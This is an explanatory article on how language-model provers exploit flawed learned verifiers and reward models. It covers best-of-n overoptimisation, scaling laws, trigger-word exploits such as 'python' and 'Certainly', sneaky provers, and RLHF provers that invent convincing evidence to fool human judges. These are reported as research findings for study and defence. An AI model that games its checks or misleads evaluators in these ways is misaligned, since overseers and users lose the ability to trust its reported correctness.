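# Adversarial provers that exploit the blind spots of learned verifiers

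## What a learned verifier is and how its mistakes become a target

A learned verifier is a machine learning model trained to judge whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. It usually learns from solutions that people or programs have already marked as right or wrong, and it returns either a verdict (accept or reject) or a score. The model that writes the solutions is the prover, which many papers call the generator or the policy. The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from the theory of interactive proofs in computer science, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true.

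Developers of large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, use learned verifiers to choose the best of a prover's attempts and to provide the prover's training signal. In both cases, the verifier's approval stands in for correctness. If the verifier accepts some wrong solutions, a prover optimized for approval can drift towards producing them.

One kind of learned verifier, the reward model, outputs a number and is typically trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Another, the judge model, is a language model that grades an answer according to written instructions.

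### Why the checker is itself a model

For some tasks, a program can check the answer mechanically, by comparing the answer to a sum with an answer key or running code against test cases. These checkers also have faults. One that compares text character by character may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", as Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checking. But a developer can read the program's rules and repair them.

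A proof in ordinary mathematical prose has no test of this kind. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue that an answer key does not help because a model can reach the right final answer through bad logic, and many theorems have no final answer to compare. Software such as Lean can check a proof line by line, but only after somebody has translated the problem and the proof into a formal language. Gupta and Joshi point out that even then, the check does not establish that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

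DeepSeek's team therefore trained a language model as the grader. It reads a proof, lists the problems it finds, and awards 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians supplied the first marks it learned from. The training was necessary because models trained only on problems with answer keys often declared wrong proofs valid, even when the flaws were obvious. A judging model is also needed in medicine, science and open-ended writing, where no answer key covers everything a good answer may contain.

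### Two kinds of error, and two properties to want

A false positive is an incorrect solution that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct solution that it rejects. Verifiers differ in which error they make more often. Gupta and Joshi report one comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. A learned verifier can also err mostly by rejecting. One reward model for mathematics in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

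Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that verifiers without an answer key tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results. This causes some false negatives, because on hard problems the verifier's own solution is often wrong, and it then rejects a prover's correct answer.

Soundness and completeness describe what a good verifier would do. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., OpenAI, 2024) defines both strictly. Let v(x, z) be the score between 0 and 1 that the verifier gives to solution z of problem x. The paper calls this score convincingness, and the score alone does not show whether z is correct.

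- Completeness: for every problem x, a helpful prover (one that earns its reward with correct solutions) writes a correct solution z, and v(x, z) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover from the same family of models, including one that sets out to deceive, v(x, z) = 0 whenever z is incorrect.

No neural network meets either standard, so in practice Kirchner and colleagues relax both. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should usually accept its solutions and rarely accept wrong ones designed to fool it with a limited amount of effort. Unlike strict soundness, which covers every possible deceiver, measured soundness covers only the attacks that somebody has tried, at the strength they used.

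### Selecting for approval and training for approval

The simpler way to optimise a prover against a verifier is best-of-n selection, which leaves the prover itself unchanged. The prover writes n solutions to the same problem, the verifier scores them all, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. DeepSeek's system used an elaborate version on competition problems. It kept a pool of 64 candidate proofs, graded each one 64 separate times, and selected the highest-scoring proofs for revision. It stopped when one proof passed all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds.

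Drawing more solutions from a prover raises the chance of getting a correct one, but also the chance of getting a wrong one that the verifier accepts. If 4% of a prover's solutions are wrong but acceptable to the verifier, 64 independent draws have about a 93% chance of including at least one. Whether that solution is selected depends on how its score compares with those of the correct solutions in the draw. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes a more severe form of the problem, in which the prover sees the verifier's feedback and adapts its next attempt. A verifier that is reliable on isolated questions can then accumulate false acceptances because it is queried repeatedly.

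Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the prover. In the version common for language models, the prover writes several solutions to a problem and the verifier gives each a reward r. The training program then computes an advantage for each solution,

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group,

and adjusts the prover's internal parameters so that solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose the prover writes four solutions and the verifier accepts one, which happens to be wrong. That solution gets an advantage of about +1.7, and the other three get about −0.6 each, including any correct one that the verifier rejected. The update makes the mistake more probable. Thousands of such updates can turn an occasional false positive into a habit, and a false positive that the prover can learn to produce at will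 is an exploit.

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both depend on how the verifier ranks solutions. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures ranking mistakes with selection error, the probability that a verifier, given two solutions of different quality, prefers the worse one. In best-of-n, a misranking can change which solution is selected, and in reinforcement learning it can flip the sign of the advantage. A verifier that scores everything too generously but ranks solutions correctly does much less harm.

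The proxy reward is the score the prover trains on, and the true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure. Overoptimisation occurs when training or selection raises the proxy reward so far that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall. This pattern is regular enough that researchers have fitted laws to it.

### The error rate depends on who is writing

A verifier's false-positive rate can change with the solutions it is given. Even when the rate stays at 5%, far more than 5% of the accepted solutions can be wrong. If a prover is right 20% of the time, then of 100 solutions, 20 are correct and 80 are wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones accepts 18 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones, so 4 of the 22 accepted solutions, or 18%, are wrong.

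Now suppose that training shifts the wrong solutions towards the verifier's weak spots until it accepts half of them, and that nothing else changes. The verifier still accepts 18 correct solutions, and 40 wrong ones come through with them. Of the 58 accepted solutions, 69% are wrong. Nobody has touched the verifier. In general, if the prover is right with probability p and the verifier accepts correct solutions at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, the wrong share of what it accepts is

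(1 − p)f / ((1 − p)f + pt).

A developer who watches only the acceptance rate sees it rise from 22% to 58%, which looks like progress, but the prover still solves 20% of its problems. If the verifier passes half of all wrong solutions, the prover would have to solve about 71% of its problems to bring the share of accepted solutions that are wrong back down to 18%.

A verifier's false-positive rate can depend on who wrote the solutions, even when no prover has trained against it. Zhou and colleagues had 15 language models write solutions and had each of them grade the results. On mathematics problems that every model had got wrong at least once, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by Meta, and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Alibaba also developed Qwen3-32B, which might account for part of the gap, but nearly all the graders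 rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions from stronger writers, and the pattern appeared in all three subject areas. The weaker writers contradicted themselves and made other surface errors, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as a missed case, and then reason from it consistently.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that testers have to measure false positives on the prover's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent at catching random mistakes and still pass the ones its prover tends to make. It also explains why repeating the check may not help. If a verifier had a 5% chance of passing any wrong solution, independently on each check, a second check would cut the rate to 0.25%. If it instead passes the same 5% of wrong solutions every time, the rate is still 5% after a hundred checks.

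Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tracked the false-positive rate during training in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. Their prover solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Its accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% when an exact checker supplied the reward. They then deliberately made the checker also accept wrong answers within a set distance of the right one. By about step 50 of a 500-step run, the false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1. Almost every solution then earned the same reward, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled at a lower accuracy than with the exact checker.

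In the same experiments, random errors at a fixed rate had a milder effect and mostly delayed learning, because the prover could not cause them. A low initial error rate did not guarantee a good outcome. When the researchers halved the zone of wrongly accepted answers, so that it lay on only one side of the truth, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the prover ended up worse.

In this experiment, the team deliberately put a flaw in an otherwise exact program, which let them track the error rate at every step. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism but does not show how often learned verifiers contain flaws that a prover can find. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a verifier's accuracy before training is weak evidence of its robustness during training. For checkers that have a reference answer, they call the drift a hypothesis, because their main evidence is the study by Zhou's team,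 whose verifiers had no reference answer and were not used in training.

### Exploits nobody asked for, and exploits made to order

In the simplest case, a prover is rewarded for a high score and is not told to deceive. Arunkumar and colleagues built an example in which the true reward can be computed exactly. A model explains why a security rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that decided the outcome. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out the real reasons for each decision. One flawed verifier in the study checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and a typical one late in training cited eight features when three decided the case. The proxy reward from this verifier reached 0.940 while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.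 The same training with the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average.

This verifier was a hand-written rule. When the team tried a judge model instead, it did no harm because it ranked explanations in roughly the right order. The size of the damage varied across the ten repetitions, but the padding verifier did worse than the exact one in all of them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use the term "unintended sophistry" for misleading behaviour that emerges from ordinary training without any developer intending it. They contrast it with intended sophistry, which researchers deliberately induce through prompts, training data or rewards, and warn that findings about intended sophistry may not carry over to the unintended kind.

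A researcher may nevertheless want a prover to produce deceptive solutions, so that the verifier can be trained on them. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded their prover in a helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in a sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convinced it. They then used the sneaky solutions, which an answer key identified as wrong, in the verifier's next round of training. Here, the same optimisation that corrupts a verifier's judgement in the first case produces labelled examples of its mistakes.

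### Hardening and the fresh attack

Hardening, called adversarial training in the wider literature, means training or repairing a verifier with the exploits found against it. A hardened verifier will normally reject the exploits it trained on, but this is weak evidence of soundness because it may have learned to recognise only those particular tricks. A fresh attack, which is a new search for exploits against the hardened verifier, gives better evidence. Kirchner and colleagues ran such attacks by training separate sneaky provers that shared no parameters with the helpful one, and counted the training steps each needed to find an exploit. They describe their set of attacks as far from complete.

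The two kinds of test can give quite different results. Gupta and Joshi describe judge models trained to reject a set of short strings that had triggered false approvals. False positives during the prover's training then fell by more than 90%, but a new search against the hardened judges still found strings that produced false-positive rates of 8.75% to 31%.

Hardening can also make a verifier reject more correct solutions. In the extreme, a verifier that rejects everything is perfectly sound but useless. In the arithmetic above, suppose that hardening cuts the accepted wrong solutions from 40 back to 4 but also halves the accepted correct ones, from 18 to 9. Then 4 of 13 accepted solutions, or 31%, are wrong, which is worse than the 18% at the start. Evaluating a hardened verifier therefore requires measuring both its false negatives on honest work and its false positives when a new prover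 searches for wrong solutions that it accepts. Studies most easily leave out the second measurement.

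## Search and reinforcement learning against a fixed verifier

A fixed verifier is not retrained while a prover works against it. Researchers at OpenAI measured overoptimisation against such verifiers with search in 2021, and with both search and reinforcement learning in 2022.

### Accuracy that peaks at 400 solutions

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school-level word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained a version of GPT-3 on 7,500 of the problems to serve as the prover. They had it write 100 solutions to each of those problems and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a copy of the prover on the marked solutions as a verifier, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the prover wrote 100 solutions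 and the system returned the one with the highest estimated probability.

A prover with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), paired with a verifier of the same size, slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter prover that answered only once.

The team then increased the number of solutions per problem while keeping both 6-billion-parameter models fixed. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions and declined after that. They inferred from the shape of the curve that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. The word "adversarial" is a little misleading, because the prover had never trained on the verifier's scores and had no incentive to deceive, so such solutions turned up simply because enough were drawn.

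A small calculation reproduces the shape. Suppose a prover writes a correct solution with probability p and, with probability q, a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one. All other wrong solutions score below the correct ones. Best-of-n then succeeds when the n draws include at least one correct solution and none of the high-scoring wrong ones:

P(success) = (1 − q)^n − (1 − p − q)^n.

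Suppose each draw has probability p = 0.2 of being correct and q = 0.001 of being wrong but fooling the verifier. One draw then succeeds 20% of the time, and ten draws succeed 88% of the time. Success peaks at about 97% with 24 draws, then drops to 67% at 400 and 37% at 1,000. On a harder problem, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.0001, success peaks at about 460 draws. A verifier fooled once in a thousand draws would look excellent in an ordinary test, but a long enough search would still find a wrong solution that fools it.

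The training labels may have contributed to the verifier's blind spots, because they counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right number through faulty reasoning. The verifier may also have missed errors because of the cues it used. A large prover with a small verifier did better than a small prover with a large verifier, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that the verifier often relied on fairly coarse cues.

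They also tried letting the top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer instead of returning only the first. With 100 solutions, letting the top three to five vote worked best, and with 3,200, about the top 30. A single wrong solution with an unusually high score cannot win such a vote, but several with the same wrong answer could.

### Fitting a curve to overoptimisation

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every point along such a curve, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a model. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking whichever it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised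 a prover against each proxy and measured how the gold reward changed.

To put search and training on one axis, they measured how far optimisation had moved the prover from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the optimised prover and π₀ the original, then

KL = average of log(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y written by π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two provers behave identically and grows as the optimised prover concentrates on answers that the original rarely wrote. If the optimised prover writes its typical answers about 7.4 times as often as the original did, the divergence is about 2, the natural logarithm of 7.4. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, d.

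For best-of-n, no measurement is necessary, because the divergence follows from n alone: KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. The gold reward, set to zero for the original prover, fitted the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β is the rate at which overoptimisation eats into it. The slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β), and the reward at that peak is α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the peak is at d = 5 with a reward of 2.5, and the reward is back to zero at d = 10.

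Reaching d = 5 by search would take about 200 billion solutions, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. A less robust proxy has a peak within reach. These are the rewards that the formula gives with α = 1 and two values of β:

| Solutions drawn (n) | KL | d | Reward, β = 0.1 | Reward, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
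| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It extrapolated well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

Reinforcement learning needed a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The formula's slope is α − β − β log d, so the reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it equals β times d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.7 with a reward of about 1.4, and the reward returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4. With β = 0.1, as in the best-of-n example, the peak would be at d ≈ 8,100, so constants from one method can't be used for the other. The formula also fails very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite. The team tried versions without this defect, but one extrapolated substantially worse and another needed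 an additional constant.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so they warn against comparing methods by KL. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), a follow-up, studied methods that train a prover directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the formula, so the rise and fall are better established than the exact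 shape of the curve.

### What proxy size and data changed

Larger proxies withstood more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed the same for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d ≈ 2.7 to d ≈ 4.5 and raises the peak reward from about 1.4 to 1.8.

More training data also helped above about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training a proxy on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward substantially, but showing it the same comparisons four times had no effect on the gold reward. The constants did not follow a clean trend with data size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 work gave no explicit law for data size.

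Surprisingly, a larger prover did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter prover started from a better position than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This result rests on only two prover sizes. Penalising the prover for moving away from its starting point raised the proxy reward at a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold reward at that distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early.

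Gao and colleagues separate two reasons why a proxy can disappoint. One is noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus an independent random error, with both normally distributed. When selection raises the proxy reward, the expected share of that gain that is real is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(error)).

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, the true reward keeps rising with the proxy reward, only more slowly, so this kind of noise cannot cause the fall.

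Noise does not explain the fall, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those the proxy trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may reward length without limit, even when more length no longer improves the answer. They associate β mostly with this failure and α with the noise. They did not expect their models to be able to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they advise caution in extrapolating the formulas to provers that can.

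The same formula can be used to estimate how much retraining the verifier might help. Suppose a developer splits the reinforcement learning into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh labels before each one. If each new proxy is as hard to exploit as the last, so that α and β stay the same, and the stage distances sum to d, the final reward rises by βd log k. In the example with β = 0.5, going to d ≈ 2.7 in four stages adds about 1.9 to a reward of 1.4. Gao and colleagues derived the βd log k gain without testing it, and they expect it to fail when the stages become very short.

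### When a correct answer exists

A verifier that judges solutions has the same structure, with correctness as the true reward. The peak that Cobbe and colleagues found, at 400 solutions, corresponds to d ≈ 2.2 under the best-of-n formula for KL.

Neither of Gao's formulas can describe accuracy far beyond the peak, because both fall without limit and accuracy cannot fall below zero. A correct solution can also earn the verifier's full score, and a prover that already earns it gains nothing by switching to an exploit. With a reward model for open-ended writing, some other answer may always score slightly higher.

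The true reward is also easier to determine for a sum or a logic puzzle, because a program can check the answer. Gao's gold reward came from another learned model, which made mistakes of its own. In one of the paper's examples, the prover was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy score was a sponge, which earned a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was one about a pothole, which got a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge.

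In the padding experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a program computed the true reward, so the fall in true reward from 0.731 to 0.667 cannot be an artefact of an imperfect gold model. A second flawed verifier checked that an explanation named the real reasons for a security decision but did not penalise extra ones. It had the same effect, with a final proxy reward of 0.974 and a final true reward of 0.692. Both verifiers were hand-written rules.

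The size of the damage did not replicate. The team measured damage as the final true reward after training with the exact checker minus that after training with the flawed one. Damage averaged 0.218 in the original runs. After the team rewrote the training program in different software, damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 across ten further runs, and in three of them it was within two standard errors of zero. The team tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and longer training, but none accounted for the difference.

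The damage depended on the prover's starting ability. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, the damage was 0.017 when it started from a true reward of 0.672, and 0.087 when it started from 0.764 after more preliminary training. This differs from Gao's result on prover size, but the experiments varied different things, and neither covered more than a couple of settings.

The hacked prover also padded its explanations on a new subject. When it explained decisions under five real access-control policies it had never seen, it still cited nearly every feature. It nevertheless had the highest combined score of all the models tested, 0.779, because that score rewards completeness enough to hide the padding.

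### Errors that a prover can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones. Random errors do not depend on the question or the solution, once we know whether the solution is correct. A systematic error creates a learnable blind spot because it depends on something in the question or solution, such as a keyword or a format, that a prover can learn to produce or avoid.

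They tested both kinds by corrupting an exact checker for arithmetic. In the systematic case, the checker accepted every solution that contained a chosen word, whatever its answer. These were the accuracies on new problems after training, with one attempt per problem:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Exact checker | 85.6% | 93.5% |
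| Accepts a random half of wrong solutions | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A checker that accepted half of all wrong solutions at random lowered Qwen's score by about three points. One that accepted a single word lowered it from 85.6% to 0.6%, below its score with no training.

The two words had such different effects because the provers used them in different kinds of answers. Provers rewarded for "Certainly" opened with it and then mostly did the sum properly. Provers rewarded for "python" learned to write Python-like code that was never run, and then to put an arbitrary number in the answer box.

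Egashira and colleagues quantify this with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage of the solutions that contain it, computed using the exact checker. A positive value means that these solutions tend to be better than the others in their group. To see what conditional advantage predicts, they trained OLMo with dozens of different three-word phrases as triggers.

A trigger did the most harm when it was common in the untrained model's solutions and went together with bad work. The trigger "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of those solutions and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat the prompt, and its accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of solutions. The model learned to solve the sums without it and reached 89% accuracy. "To the result" was common and had a positive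 conditional advantage, and accuracy levelled off at 68%.

If an exploit is rare enough in a prover's outputs, the prover may never learn it. The team repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. This model never produced the word, so it was never rewarded for it, and it trained as if the checker were exact.

Whether the prover exploits the trigger also depends on how reliably it works. When the checker accepted wrong solutions containing "python" only half the time, the prover did not exploit it, and training was close to normal with a slight delay. At 80%, training slowed substantially but did not collapse completely. Gupta and Joshi's survey attributes the failure of the half-time trigger to a conditional advantage that was too low. That seems doubtful, because conditional advantage is measured with the exact checker and does not depend on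 how often the flawed one accepts the trigger. Average rewards offer a simpler explanation. A wrong solution with the trigger earns 0.5 on average, so trying to solve the sum earns a higher average reward once the prover is right more than half the time. But early in training it was right only about a fifth of the time, so average rewards cannot fully explain the result either.

Occasional access to the exact checker partly fixed the problem. When the team used it for one training step in ten, the runs that would have levelled off recovered most of their lost accuracy. Preventing the "python" collapse required using the exact checker at every other step. In most cases the prover kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct work.

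### Why the error rate is a poor guide

For random errors, a short formula does most of the work. Let f be the verifier's false-positive rate and g its false-negative rate. A wrong solution then earns an average reward of f and a correct one earns 1 − g. Reinforcement learning compares solutions within a group, so what counts is the difference between them:

J = 1 − f − g.

If f = 0.2 and g = 0.3, then J = 0.5, and the signal separating correct from wrong solutions is half as strong as with a perfect verifier. Learning is slower but still moves in the right direction. At J = 0 the verifier gives no information about correctness, and when J is negative the prover learns to produce wrong solutions.

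Some experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit this formula well. In one, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions (J = 0.2), and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without flips. The formula doesn't always hold. With 30% of rewards flipped (J = 0.4), it predicts only slower learning, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed. In a coding experiment, false positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J.

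The formula fails if the prover can change f. Some of Egashira's runs collapsed even though their false-positive rate was very low at the start, when J would have been close to 1 and the verifier would have looked nearly perfect. This is why Gupta and Joshi give more weight to the kind of error than to how often it occurs. Noise that a prover cannot influence usually just slows its learning, whereas false positives that it can learn to trigger may make it stall or collapse.

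Systematic errors are less dangerous when the prover cannot develop a strategy for exploiting them. The survey describes a study of programming problems with test cases that some incorrect programs could pass. Training with these tests raised the reward by 8.4 points more than training with better ones, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.2 points.

Provers can also learn to get around a verifier's systematic false negatives. Egashira and colleagues built a checker that rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic. OLMo learned to fill its answers with repetitive English words, which made the language detector fail.

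Random errors are not always mild, however. Arunkumar and colleagues made the checker misread each cited feature with a probability of 15%, which corrupted about 80% of the explanations it scored. The true reward ended at 0.678, almost as low as the 0.667 of the padding run. A developer would have had more warning with the noisy checker, because its reported reward fell further than the true reward did, while the padding checker reported near-perfect results.

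The survey's most direct evidence on learned verifiers comes from an experiment in which Huang and colleagues compared a rule-based checker with judge models on mathematics problems. The judges were more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but during training the prover hacked a judge fine-tuned to write out its verdicts, and the judge's reward began to diverge from the true reward near step 450. Training against the rule-based checker only left the prover with a lower final accuracy. The prover did not hack a verifier that returned a score without writing anything. Gupta and Joshi also cite runs in which provers exploited process reward models, which score a solution step by step.

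Huang's verifiers were different kinds of checker with different blind spots, and the more accurate one was easier to exploit. This is in some tension with a hypothesis that Gao and colleagues tested in 2022, that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for it, but their proxies all came from one family and learned from the same gold model.

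Of the 58 studies, 46 trained a prover. Of those 46, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical, so the evidence on training is narrower than the number of studies suggests. This may matter for exploits in particular, because whether a prover finds one depends on what it tended to write before training.

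## Training for approval: when persuasive answers are not sound ones

Many learned verifiers imitate human judges, who also accept wrong answers. Persuasiveness, the human counterpart of convincingness, is how readily a person accepts an answer, whether or not it is correct. A developer who trains a prover on human verdicts may want more answers that the judge accepts, or more that are both accepted and correct. These goals are easy to confuse because a prover that gets better at its task usually raises both numbers.

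In this invented example they come apart. A prover answers 100 questions before training and 100 after it, and the same judge reviews both sets:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 before, 37 after | 14 before, 13 after |
| Wrong | 15 before, 28 after | 35 before, 22 after |

The judge approves 65 answers, up from 51, but the prover is right 50 times in both sets, and the judge approves only one more correct answer. Its false-positive rate rises from 30% (15 of 50 wrong answers) to 56% (28 of 50), so soundness has fallen.

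With p, t and f as before (the prover's accuracy, and the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers),

approval = pt + (1 − p)f.

The developer wants the first term to grow, but a reward for approval increases just as much when the second term grows, so training raises whichever is easier to raise. If the prover cannot get better at the task, p stays the same and training can only make its answers more persuasive.

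### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen and colleagues measured this effect on people. They trained provers against a reward model, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the first task, a prover built on Meta's Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. Each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text). In the second task, a prover built on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test, and there were 34 tests on average.

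The question-answering prover trained against one of two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programs, the team first found that people checking code wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. It then rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. True correctness correlated with those verdicts at only 0.49.

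The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. Readers had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them. Students had ten minutes per program and could run it on tests of their own. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. After training, approval rose in all three setups while correctness barely moved:

| Setup | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | False-positive rate |
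|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The team computed the false-positive rates only on questions that the prover got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

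Simple arithmetic shows how much of the extra approval went to wrong answers. Approval and the error rate both include the wrong answers that the judges accepted, so adding the two and subtracting the share of correct answers gives twice the share that were wrong but accepted. For programs, if correctness stayed flat, that share grew by half of 14.3 + 14.4, or about 14 points, which is the whole gain in approval. For questions under the general reward, it grew by 8.4 points, while approval grew by 9.4. Under the task-specific reward, it grew by 10.8 points while approval grew by only 6.0, so the judges must have accepted fewer correct answers than before.

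Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors after the prover's training, but they hadn't become careless. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained prover (558 seconds against 540) and used their full three minutes on questions in both conditions. When Wen's team trained provers on true correctness instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong answers fooled people far less often.

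Before training, the question-answering prover often invented irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it invented more convincing evidence, including statistics that one judge gave as a reason for agreeing. It also quoted selectively from the passage and kept its argument consistent. Wrong programs written after training passed all three to five tests that a judge wrote, while earlier ones typically failed the first. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges stopped reading the code and relied on their tests. In one comparison, the trained prover's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier prover's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was easy to spot.

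Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Similar probes had detected flawed programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them. On the RLHF prover, the probe did little better than guessing.

### What the prover could not have known

Wen and colleagues present their setup as standard practice, but Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that the question-answering prover saw only the opening of each story during training. They estimate that for 86–88% of the questions, the opening did not contain enough information to determine the answer. The reward model did not see the story at all. As a result, p in the formula above could hardly rise, whatever the prover did.

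They reproduced the original pattern of rising reward and slipping accuracy under the general reward, and noticed that their prover chose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the prover reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. So the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, though the team could not tell which.

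The rerun by Chandna and colleagues covered one of the three setups and did not involve human judges. For programming, they found that about 35% of the problem statements had been cut short and that a cap on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain that prover. According to them, the original team regards the missing information as part of the design, because real judges under time pressure cannot check long documents either. That is a fair reason to withhold information from the reward model, but a weaker one to withhold it from the prover, since a developer has little reason to hide the material a question is about.

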